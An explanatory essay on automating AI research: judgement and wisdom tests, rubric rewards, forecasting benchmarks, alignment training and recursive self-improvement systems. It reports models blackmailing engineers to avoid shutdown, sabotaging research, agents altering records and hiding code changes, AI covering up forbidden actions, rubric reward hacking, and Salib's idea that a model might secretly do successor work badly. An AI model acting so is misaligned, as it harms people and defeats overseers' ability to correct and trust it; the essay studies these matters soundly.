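TasteVal offers some direct evidence on how much it matters to know the target. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told two Claude models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts used for comparison had also known how the score was calculated, and might have done worse without that information too. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used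 public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

So models can do some of the work that Wu describes, at least when a person has already set the goal. Patel is probably right that AI research can advance a long way on the measures it has, and that a lack of deep questions will not stop it soon. Wu's objection still applies to a loop without people, which would have to detect when rising scores no longer reflected real progress and replace measures that had stopped being useful. Until it could do that, its progress would be lopsided. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* warns that AI doing AI research would by default focus on what can be measured, and there is no equivalent of held-out text for testing whether a model is honest or gives wise advice.

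## Learning judgement, wisdom and tradeoffs

A system that could pose good research questions would still have to decide what to do when its instructions were vague, its information was incomplete and its aims conflicted. This takes judgement, wisdom and the ability to make tradeoffs. These are different abilities and each needs its own kind of test, although people use "judgement" and "wisdom" more or less interchangeably and both involve tradeoffs.

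### What judgement and wisdom involve

A system needs judgement when it has to choose without a precise goal or a certain outcome. Suppose a manager tells an agent to improve the company's website before a sale in three weeks. The agent has to work out what the manager would count as an improvement, and whether it could finish a full redesign in time. Forecasting contests test only how well a system handles uncertain outcomes, because their questions are already precise. To test how it handles vague goals, people can give it instructions like the manager's and see how often they have to correct the result.

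In one such measure, from Anthropic, a Claude model reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did the user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The size of the rise is uncertain because the mix of work may have changed over that time and a Claude model did the grading.

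Wisdom is knowing the limits of one's knowledge, weighing several perspectives and seeing which aims are worth having. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that people need wisdom for problems that analysis cannot settle. For example, it may be impossible to list every outcome, or the situation may be unlike anything the person has met before. Some decisions, such as whether to have a child, also change what the person wants.

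According to Johnson and colleagues, people handle such problems by using rules of thumb and imagining how events might unfold. But these strategies often give conflicting advice, so people also need metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage their own thinking. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, and the cardiologist shows wisdom by recognising which one applies. Metacognition also includes noticing when more information is needed and rejecting a conclusion that makes no sense. Johnson and colleagues thought the AI systems of the time were particularly weak at metacognition, because these systems often gave an invented answer instead of "I don't know".

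Knowing one's limits is the easiest part of wisdom to test. A test could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −3 for a wrong one. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so a system does well only if it can identify which of its answers are that reliable.

For the rest, Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and raters score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance. An AI would need new and more detailed stories, because the published ones appear in its training text. Some should involve dilemmas an agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could rate the reflections if their scores agreed with human raters' scores.

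These tests have to assess the reasoning as well as the choice, since someone can choose well for foolish reasons. Reasoning is getting harder to assess. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So a thoughtful written reflection may be weak evidence of how such a model reached its decision.

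### Why a tradeoff needs more than one score

A tradeoff is a choice in which doing better on one aim means doing worse on another, so making it requires judging how much of one is worth giving up for the other. An engineer choosing between two designs faces a tradeoff if each design is better on a different aim.

| Design | Speed | Safety | Total with weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety | Total with equal weights |
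|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Design A wins if speed has a weight of 0.7, and design B wins if the weights are equal. If w is the weight on speed, A's total is 40 + 50w and B's is always 70, so they tie when w is 0.6. At that weight, one point of speed is worth 1.5 points of safety. Better measurements of speed and safety would not help the engineer decide how many points of safety a point of speed should be worth.

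A system could try to infer the weight from people's choices. If the engineer picks B over A, the weight on speed must be below 0.6. If the engineer then picks a design that scores 85 for speed and 60 for safety over B, the weight must be above 0.4. More choices would narrow the range further. But the result would apply only to that engineer and that kind of product. Someone designing a video game would probably accept less safety than someone designing a ventilator.

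Averaging many people's ratings can also hide their preferences. If half the raters put a weight of 0.8 on speed and the other half put 0.4, A gets 80 from one group and 60 from the other. Its average is 70, the same as B's. A system that learned only from average ratings would treat the designs as equally good, although every rater had a clear preference.

A weighted total may also be the wrong formula. Suppose design C scores 62 for both speed and safety, and design D scores 40 for speed and 90 for safety. Whatever the weights, either A or D will total at least 65, so C, which always totals 62, can never rank first. Yet C is a reasonable choice for someone who needs a product with no serious weakness. Someone else might require a safety score of at least 50, which would exclude A however fast it was. A system therefore has to learn which kind of rule applies as well as the numbers to put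 into it.

Johnson and colleagues go further and argue that some values cannot be put on a common scale at all. They add that people disagree about values and that values change over time, so training AI on today's values could hold back moral progress. They would rather train it to reason well. For example, it might lean towards inaction when an action would be harmful according to any of several conflicting human norms. But this rule gives more weight to avoiding harm than to the benefits lost through inaction, so training AI to reason well still requires deciding how much each aim matters.

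### Rubrics applied by a model

Developers can train a system on open-ended choices by writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For business advice, a developer might award four points for identifying the main risk, three for considering the strongest opposing view, and three for explaining what evidence would change the recommendation. Another model scores each answer against the rubric, and the training program uses the total as the reward. This method can grade thousands of answers an hour on subjects where no program can check the result.

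The points also set how much each criterion counts, so whoever writes the rubric has already made the tradeoff between them. In this example, identifying the main risk counts for more than either of the other two criteria. If the rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the advice is legal, training doesn't reward the system for learning it.

Rubrics are also open to reward hacking. A system can earn points for admitting uncertainty by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. The test that penalizes wrong answers would detect this, because a system that was equally cautious about everything would decline questions it could have answered. But that penalty only works when someone knows the right answer, and developers use rubrics mainly for questions where nobody does.

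### Outcomes that arrive late

A system could instead learn from how its decisions turn out. If it takes six months to see whether a product launch succeeded, a system that handles one launch at a time gets two results a year and needs 50 years to see 100. A system that practises programming can get 5,000 results an hour.

A thousand copies of a model could handle launches at the same time and get 2,000 lessons a year, but the first lessons would still take six months to arrive. By then, a newer model might have replaced the one that made the decisions. One recession could also make hundreds of launches fail, so the lessons would not be independent. And because each launch involves hundreds of smaller decisions but produces only one result, it is hard to tell which decisions caused that result.

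Developers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the company LightningRod trained a forecasting model on 100,000 past questions. At two questions a year, collecting that many results would take 50,000 years. If the outcomes are in the model's training text, or the model can look them up, it will learn to recall or find answers instead of predicting them.

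Past events are less useful for learning to make decisions, because they show only what happened after the choice someone made. The record of a failed launch does not show whether delaying the launch would have prevented the failure.

Patel suggests a much more ambitious test of the same kind: train an AI only on text written before 1700 and see how quickly it can work out general relativity. Physicists took another two centuries, but anyone could now check the AI's answer immediately. There may be too little text from before 1700 to train a strong model, though.

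A simulation can show what each choice would have led to. It works well when people know the rules, as in Go. But a simulated product launch needs simulated customers, whose reactions depend on someone's assumptions about how customers behave. A system that trains in the simulation for long enough will learn to exploit any mistakes in those assumptions.

Simulations are better suited to finding bad decisions in situations that would be too dangerous to test in real life. In a study on Anthropic's alignment research blog, some AI agents in simulated workplaces altered records and hid a change to the code. These results don't show how often agents would do this in real workplaces, but developers can use them to build tests and safeguards.

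The remaining option is to use a proxy available sooner. A company might judge its launch by weekly customer complaints instead of waiting six months, which gives 26 times as many lessons. The proxy can help even if it is far from perfect. If it is linearly related to the final outcome with a correlation of 0.5, options that score two standard deviations above average on the proxy will typically be one standard deviation above average on the outcome.

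That correlation comes from past launches, however, and training can weaken it. A system rewarded for fewer complaints may learn to make complaining harder. The company would still need the six-month results to check whether the proxy was working, even if they came too rarely to train on.

### What forecasting contests have found

Forecasting is one area where people can score judgement about uncertain outcomes. A forecaster gives a probability for an event, such as a candidate winning an election, and waits to see whether it happens. One common measure, the Brier score, is

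(p − x)²,

where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.28, while a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. The best strategy is always to give one's honest estimate, so the measure rewards a forecaster for knowing how sure to be.

In October 2025, leading models were still less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably caught up by July 2026. They first matched superforecasters on questions generated automatically from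 sources such as economic statistics. A system from the company Cassi then ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which are closer to those that people usually forecast.

The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and AI. In 2025, a system from the company Mantic finished eighth out of 549 and was the first AI to reach the top ten. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the contest for the first time.

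Contest rankings are a rough guide to skill. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest. Many entrants also answer only a few questions, which makes regular entrants look better. One bot in the spring contest ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, and also 33rd against just the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

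Metaculus's direct comparison of AI bots with professional forecasters is more informative. Metaculus picked the professionals for their forecasting records and compared the combined forecasts of ten of them with those of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the following scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

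| Round | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant. If the two teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A real difference could still have gone undetected. The bots did better as a team than individually. When Wilson ranked every forecaster separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots didn't help.

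In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) suggests that the improvement comes from AI's ability to do extensive research quickly. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville still thinks AI has worse judgement than people in general, because it lacks the unspoken knowledge of how things tend to go that people gain from experience. But people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's agent could read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitor Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, it can do research that would take de Neufville a week.

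So AI may have caught up partly by needing less of the kind of judgement that people use. This matters little if the aim is an accurate forecast, but more for decisions with few relevant records to search, such as how to organise a new kind of laboratory. De Neufville also notes that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that people would make.

A perfect forecaster could still make bad decisions by misjudging how good or bad the outcomes would be. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a risky experiment a 70% chance of success. If failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good, the experiment isn't worth running, because the chance of success would have to exceed 75%. If failure would do only twice as much harm, the required chance is about 67%, so the experiment is worth running.

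### Principles with reasons

Developers can also write down how they want a system to act and why, and train it on explanations of those principles. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) on a problem Anthropic had found earlier. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes did serious harm to achieve their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

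The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. They then produced new examples by telling Claude to think carefully about its principles and uncertainty, and removed that instruction from the examples before training on them. The resulting answers explained why the good choice was better, and training on them helped much more.

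| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the training data for the last row, a person faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, whereas in the tests Claude faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. The advice data used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas but worked equally well. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated check of its conduct. Training directly on the dilemmas helped less in situations that didn't resemble them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, almost never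 blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Claude wrote most of the advice data itself. It invented a dilemma, drafted an answer, and then revised the answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A model can therefore improve its conduct a great deal by checking its own work against a written standard, although people wrote the standard in this case.

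In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate tests, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. The answers that included reasons also came from more careful instructions or extra revision, so they may have been better in other ways. The model could also learn to give good explanations without always acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good character depended partly on the name.

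In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found both narrow and broad effects depending on the training data. But Anthropic had used that study's methods on every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, so Lindsey's account suggests that the methods had not solved the problem. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

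Other results are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misconduct, such as deception and flattery, without making a model much less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the agents' results.

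All ten failures already had public tests, so the agents started with a definition of what to reduce. The results show that AI can improve the conduct of other AI when people have defined the misconduct and built tests for it. They are weaker evidence that AI can reduce misconduct nobody has thought to test for, which is where alignment training seems to fail most often.

Bad behaviour can carry over too. Researchers have found that models trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice and deceiving people in unrelated situations. A self-improving system that picked up a bad habit from one flawed training task could therefore pass on other bad behaviours to its successor as well.

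### Whether judgement will arrive with scale

Anthropic suggests that AI might eventually acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes and to understand what people believe. On this view, larger models with more training will develop judgement in the same way. The forecasting results support this view, because the bot team went from 20 points behind the professionals to about one point behind in less than a year. The rise in Claude's success on open-ended tasks also supports it.

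However, both abilities improved where people could measure them. Forecasting has an exact score and a large stock of past questions, and an engineer can usually tell whether an open-ended coding task has worked. There is no similar record of which aims turned out to be worth having. The advice experiment is also hard to explain by scale alone, since 3 million tokens of well-chosen text helped more than 30 million tokens of ordinary examples.

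Others argue that judgement requires experience of the world. Johnson and colleagues expect AI to learn some rules of thumb by trial and error, much as people do, but doubt that this would teach it when to use each one. Ordinary training rewards a good final answer, even if the model reached it for the wrong reasons. They suggest first training a model to recognise situations that call for qualities such as humility, and then training it to act accordingly. They also think that no test can replace experience with real people, so society should give these systems responsibility gradually.

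Forecasting shows that AI can do without much direct experience if it reads enough about other people's. But much of working life is never recorded, so AI can't read about it. An agent that kept a memory of its own work could fill some of these gaps, though it would still have to wait for results that take a long time to arrive.

A related argument is that good judgement depends on having something to lose. People do tend to think harder about decisions when they will bear the consequences. Training rewards give an AI a kind of stake, since they change what it becomes. But the blackmail tests suggest that giving an AI more to lose can make its judgement worse. Models facing shutdown sometimes reasoned that they had to survive to achieve their goals, then used this to justify blackmail. The nature of the stakes and whose interests they reflect seem to matter more than whether the AI has any.

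Today's methods may not be enough. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, as opposed to a competent one, and that this might need an idea as important as the Transformer. The evidence so far doesn't rule this out. Forecasting has improved quickly with existing methods, but it doesn't involve choosing aims, and Lindsey's account suggests that good conduct still doesn't carry over reliably to new situations.

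A system without people would also have the most trouble checking its choice of aims. In the advice experiment, Claude could compare its answers with a constitution that people had written. If a later system rewrote the constitution and used the new version to grade its successor, a high grade would show only that the successor's answers fit the new version, much as majority voting shows only which answer a model gives most often. People could read the new constitution and object, but this would be difficult if the system's judgement had become better than theirs. Johnson and colleagues leave open how people would recognise an AI wiser than themselves.

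## What makes self-improvement recursive

A system with all the abilities covered so far could do good research on AI, including research on itself. Its self-improvement would be recursive only if each improved version were also better at making the next improvement. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for any AI system that helps to modify itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version for further work and improvement. A system could meet that definition without getting any better at improving itself.

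### Better answers, lasting improvements and better improvers

Suppose a programming agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug. If it makes five attempts and keeps one that passes the tests, its chance rises to about 83%, but the agent itself hasn't changed. If the agent edits its own code to always make five attempts, the improvement lasts, though the agent may be no better at finding the next useful edit. It gets better at improving itself if, for example, it builds a tool for tracing the common cause of its failures, and its later edits then help more often.

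A rising score doesn't show whether a system has become better at improving itself. If an agent's score goes from 40 to 50 and then to 58, its ability to improve itself may not have changed, and the second gain may be smaller because the agent made the easy changes first. Or the agent may have become better at improving itself while the remaining changes became harder to find.

To separate these possibilities, researchers can have the original system and the improved one each try to improve an identical copy of a fresh system. Both get the same computing power and an evaluator that neither can alter. If the fresh system scores 40, and the original raises its copy to 50 while the improved version raises its copy to 56, then the improved version is the better improver.

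A paper on robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), puts this comparison into symbols. Let P(L₀) be the system that an improver P produces from a starting system L₀ on a fixed budget, and let J be the evaluator's score. An ordinary improvement from L to L′ means that

J(L′) > J(L),

whereas a better improver P′ has to satisfy

J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)).

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) specifies that the fresh systems must be identical, including their memories. The improvers can keep their own code and notes, since these may be what makes them good at improving other systems. To measure how much the notes contribute, researchers can repeat the comparison without the notes from earlier rounds.

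They also need enough runs. If single runs typically vary by five points, three runs of each improver are too few to reliably detect a six-point difference, but 25 of each are enough. Passing the test once shows only that one improver is better than another. For the process to be recursive, the better improver must then produce one that is better still.

A system that could keep passing this test would have to meet five requirements:

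- It can change the parts of itself that limit its performance. An agent that can edit only its prompts cannot repair a weakness in the underlying model.
- Its changes persist, so that each round starts from the results of the last.
- An independent evaluator decides which changes to keep, which limits reward hacking.
- It has enough computing power to try many changes and test them, since most will fail.
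- Its successors are better improvers.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It starts with two routines. One interacts with the outside world using any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs that they would help.

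The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. Utility might be the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime, minus a penalty for the computation it uses. When the searcher proves that a particular rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving the program unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite.

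To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove that making it now is better than leaving its program alone and continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each accepted rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine might delete its proof searcher near the end of its lifetime if it could prove that the resources needed for more searching would outweigh the benefit.

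The drawback is that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Some will always be out of reach, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But even ordinary improvements are too hard to prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a programming agent. The tool sounds useful, but it might make an agent perform worse if its model was trained to work differently. Proving that it helps would require establishing how a neural network with billions of adjustable values would behave on tasks it had not yet been given.

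Trying the tool on 200 tasks would give most engineers enough evidence to decide. The Gödel machine could use those results only if its axioms stated how past results bear on future ones, and nobody knows how to write such axioms for a realistic environment. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much either where no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt unproven changes and undo the ones that turn out badly.

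### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with this kind of trial. It starts with a single programming agent, built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. Each of the 80 rounds has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
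2. A model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

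The archive matters because a useful change may lower the score at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A version of the program that kept only the latest agent made less progress, because one bad change made all later improvements harder.

The agents' score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. They had learned to edit single passages instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The final agent also scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had never used, compared with 19% for the first agent. Some of this gain must come from using more computing power on each task, since the agent makes several attempts.

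Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. This version's scores rose early but soon levelled off, well below those of the full system. This is evidence that the later agents were better improvers, but it is weaker than the test described above. In the full system, the improver and the thing it was improving changed together, and nobody gave the first and last agents the same fresh system to work on.

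The design assumes that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because changing its own code is a programming task. If the tasks were writing poems, getting better at them would not help the agent edit its code. Even in programming, an agent can score higher without being better at improving itself. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes, therefore rates an agent by how well all its descendants do. Huxiu reports that the newer system scored 88.3% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly above the Darwin Gödel Machine, in well under half the time.

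Another weakness is that people wrote the procedure that turns test logs into proposals, and the agents cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes into one program that the system can edit in full. Among other changes, the system added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance.

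They then came close to running the test. They took hyperagents that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing better agents. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes, not from a good problem-solver carried over from the earlier tasks. This is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at making improvements in a way that carries over to other work. The researchers caution that they used fixed tasks and unchanging models, and have not shown self-improvement that speeds itself up.

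### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco's AIDE² is aimed more directly at AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a script for training a model, until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps the rewrite if the research agent's average score on hidden data goes up.

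In the eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the seven that AIDE² accepted raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had worked on for two years, scored 0.749. In two other complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Even if all 100 versions had been equally good, the record grade would have risen about four times by luck. Tests on four sets of tasks not used for selection are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the run. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so progress was uneven.

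The accepted changes are the kind an engineer might make. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, whereas the final one switches among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. The final agent also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full record. This made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, which leaves money for more attempts on a fixed budget.

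However, the improved agents wrote none of the 99 rewrites. Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote them all, and the agents it was rewriting ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The eight-day run therefore produced lasting improvements in a research agent, but did not test whether that agent had become better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues examined this separately in what they call the ignition test. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Both started from the same research agent and made three runs of 50 steps.

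The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion from either difference, and more runs would have cost too much. The comparison was also demanding because the production agent had produced all the improvements. The researchers did not test the original, unimproved agent in the outer loop. That test would have shown whether the five rewrites accepted by step 47 had made the agent a better improver.

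### A model that edits its own weights

The systems above change the code around a model. In Self-Rewriting, the model changes its own weights, the adjustable values that training normally sets. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model could write code to inspect and change the weights, but the researchers blocked every form of training. In each session it could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or look at its internal activity.

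The model found that nearly all of its finished answers were right, and that it lost most of its marks by running out of space. In one case it reached the answer, then kept repeating that it was about to write it down until it hit the limit. So it looked for edits that would help it stop. The researchers' program tested each proposed edit on problems the model could not see, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

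Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The researchers tested the edits on 490 new problems, on which the original model scored 57.2%.

| Session | The edit | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a setting that controls how fast earlier text fades, in 7 layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed, in the last layer's output, a pattern of activity that differed between finished and unfinished answers | 61.3% |
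| 8 | Raised the fading setting slightly, in all 48 layers that have it | 63.8% |

The best edit, from session 8, reduced the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%. That drop is about as large as the 6.6-point gain in accuracy, so the model probably improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics. Still, it found both the problem and the fix by itself, and the improvement requires no extra computation per answer.

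Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, although Huxiu describes the result as eight consecutive rounds of improvement. The scores in the table rise because the three edits happened to come in that order. Three unrelated results would land in rising order one time in six. If the session 8 edit had come first, the later submissions would have scored lower.

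Fan and colleagues also used noise to overwrite a small block of weights in a copy of the model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to 0%. The undamaged model found the fault by detecting a value 1,397 times the typical size in one matrix, then limited the extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at both tasks, which suggests that larger models may be better at them.

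Self-Rewriting did not test for recursion. It never put the edited model in charge of a session, and it leaves that for future work. A test could compare the original and edited models by having each edit a fresh copy of the original weights. Because most sessions ended in withdrawal, the test would probably need dozens of sessions for each model.

### How the systems compare

| System | What it can change | Do changes build on one another? | Evaluator | Computing power | Better improvers? |
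|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its code | Yes | Proof from axioms | Proofs could take longer than its lifetime | Nobody has built a practical one |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Yes | Programming tests | About two weeks a run | Indirect evidence |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the code that makes changes | Yes | Tests for each kind of task | A set number of rounds | Yes, on one new kind of task |
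| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Yes | Hidden scores | Eight days, with a fixed budget per task | Inconclusive |
| Self-Rewriting | Most of the model's weights | No | Problems the model cannot see | A few hours a session on one graphics chip | Not tested |

None of the working systems trains a new model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out because training is expensive. Better tools can get more out of a model, but at some point the model itself limits further improvement.

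In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They find no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Self-Rewriting, which appeared later, doesn't change that conclusion, because nobody has tested whether the edited model is better at making further improvements. Early gains can also reverse, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, so even a clearly positive result from such a test would need repeating over several rounds.

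### Whether an AI would want a better successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that a capable AI would choose to improve itself. People who worry about AI usually assume that it would if given the chance, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. The successor might have different aims, and almost any aim would give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources.

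Copying its own goal into a successor may not help an AI achieve that goal. Suppose an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI with the same rule, the successor gets credit only for its own clips, so the two compete for steel and the original would lose.

Salib argues that whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making sure that a successor shares its aims. An AI that could improve itself but did not see the danger would go ahead, while one that saw the danger but could not control its successor's aims would stop. Salib considers the second case more likely, because people already understand the danger but do not yet know how to control an AI's aims. Salib therefore predicts that, if the choice is left to the AIs, progress will level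 off for a time near human ability.

The paper-clip example depends on an AI that cares about how many clips it makes itself. An AI that wanted there to be more paper clips, whoever made them, would welcome a better clip-maker with the same aim. It would still have to make sure the new AI kept that aim, which is the harder part of Salib's argument. But small changes it could test and undo would carry less risk than building a new AI from scratch.

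People also fear more capable AI and keep building it, partly because they expect their rivals to. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid such a race more easily than people can, but concedes that people might build the successor anyway. In today's companies, a model may write much of the code for its successor, but people decide whether to train it. A reluctant model would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly.

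The models in the experiments above edited themselves when asked, and Self-Rewriting's model withdrew edits because they scored badly. These results provide little evidence about Salib's prediction, since the changes were small and the models may have had no lasting aims to protect. If Salib is right, reluctance to self-edit would appear only in more capable systems, and developers might find it hard to distinguish from a lack of ability.

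### What counts as the "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is when improvement depends on a signal that something has to produce and occasionally change. In a company, people choose the tests, collect the data and decide which results to believe. If these people are part of the self, then engineers who used computers to design better computers were already improving themselves recursively; otherwise, the AI is not doing all of the improving.

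Salvaggio also argues that a closed loop would degrade. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the feedback produces a howl. Many copies of one model may likewise converge on the same ideas because they share the same training. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the experiments, but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again.

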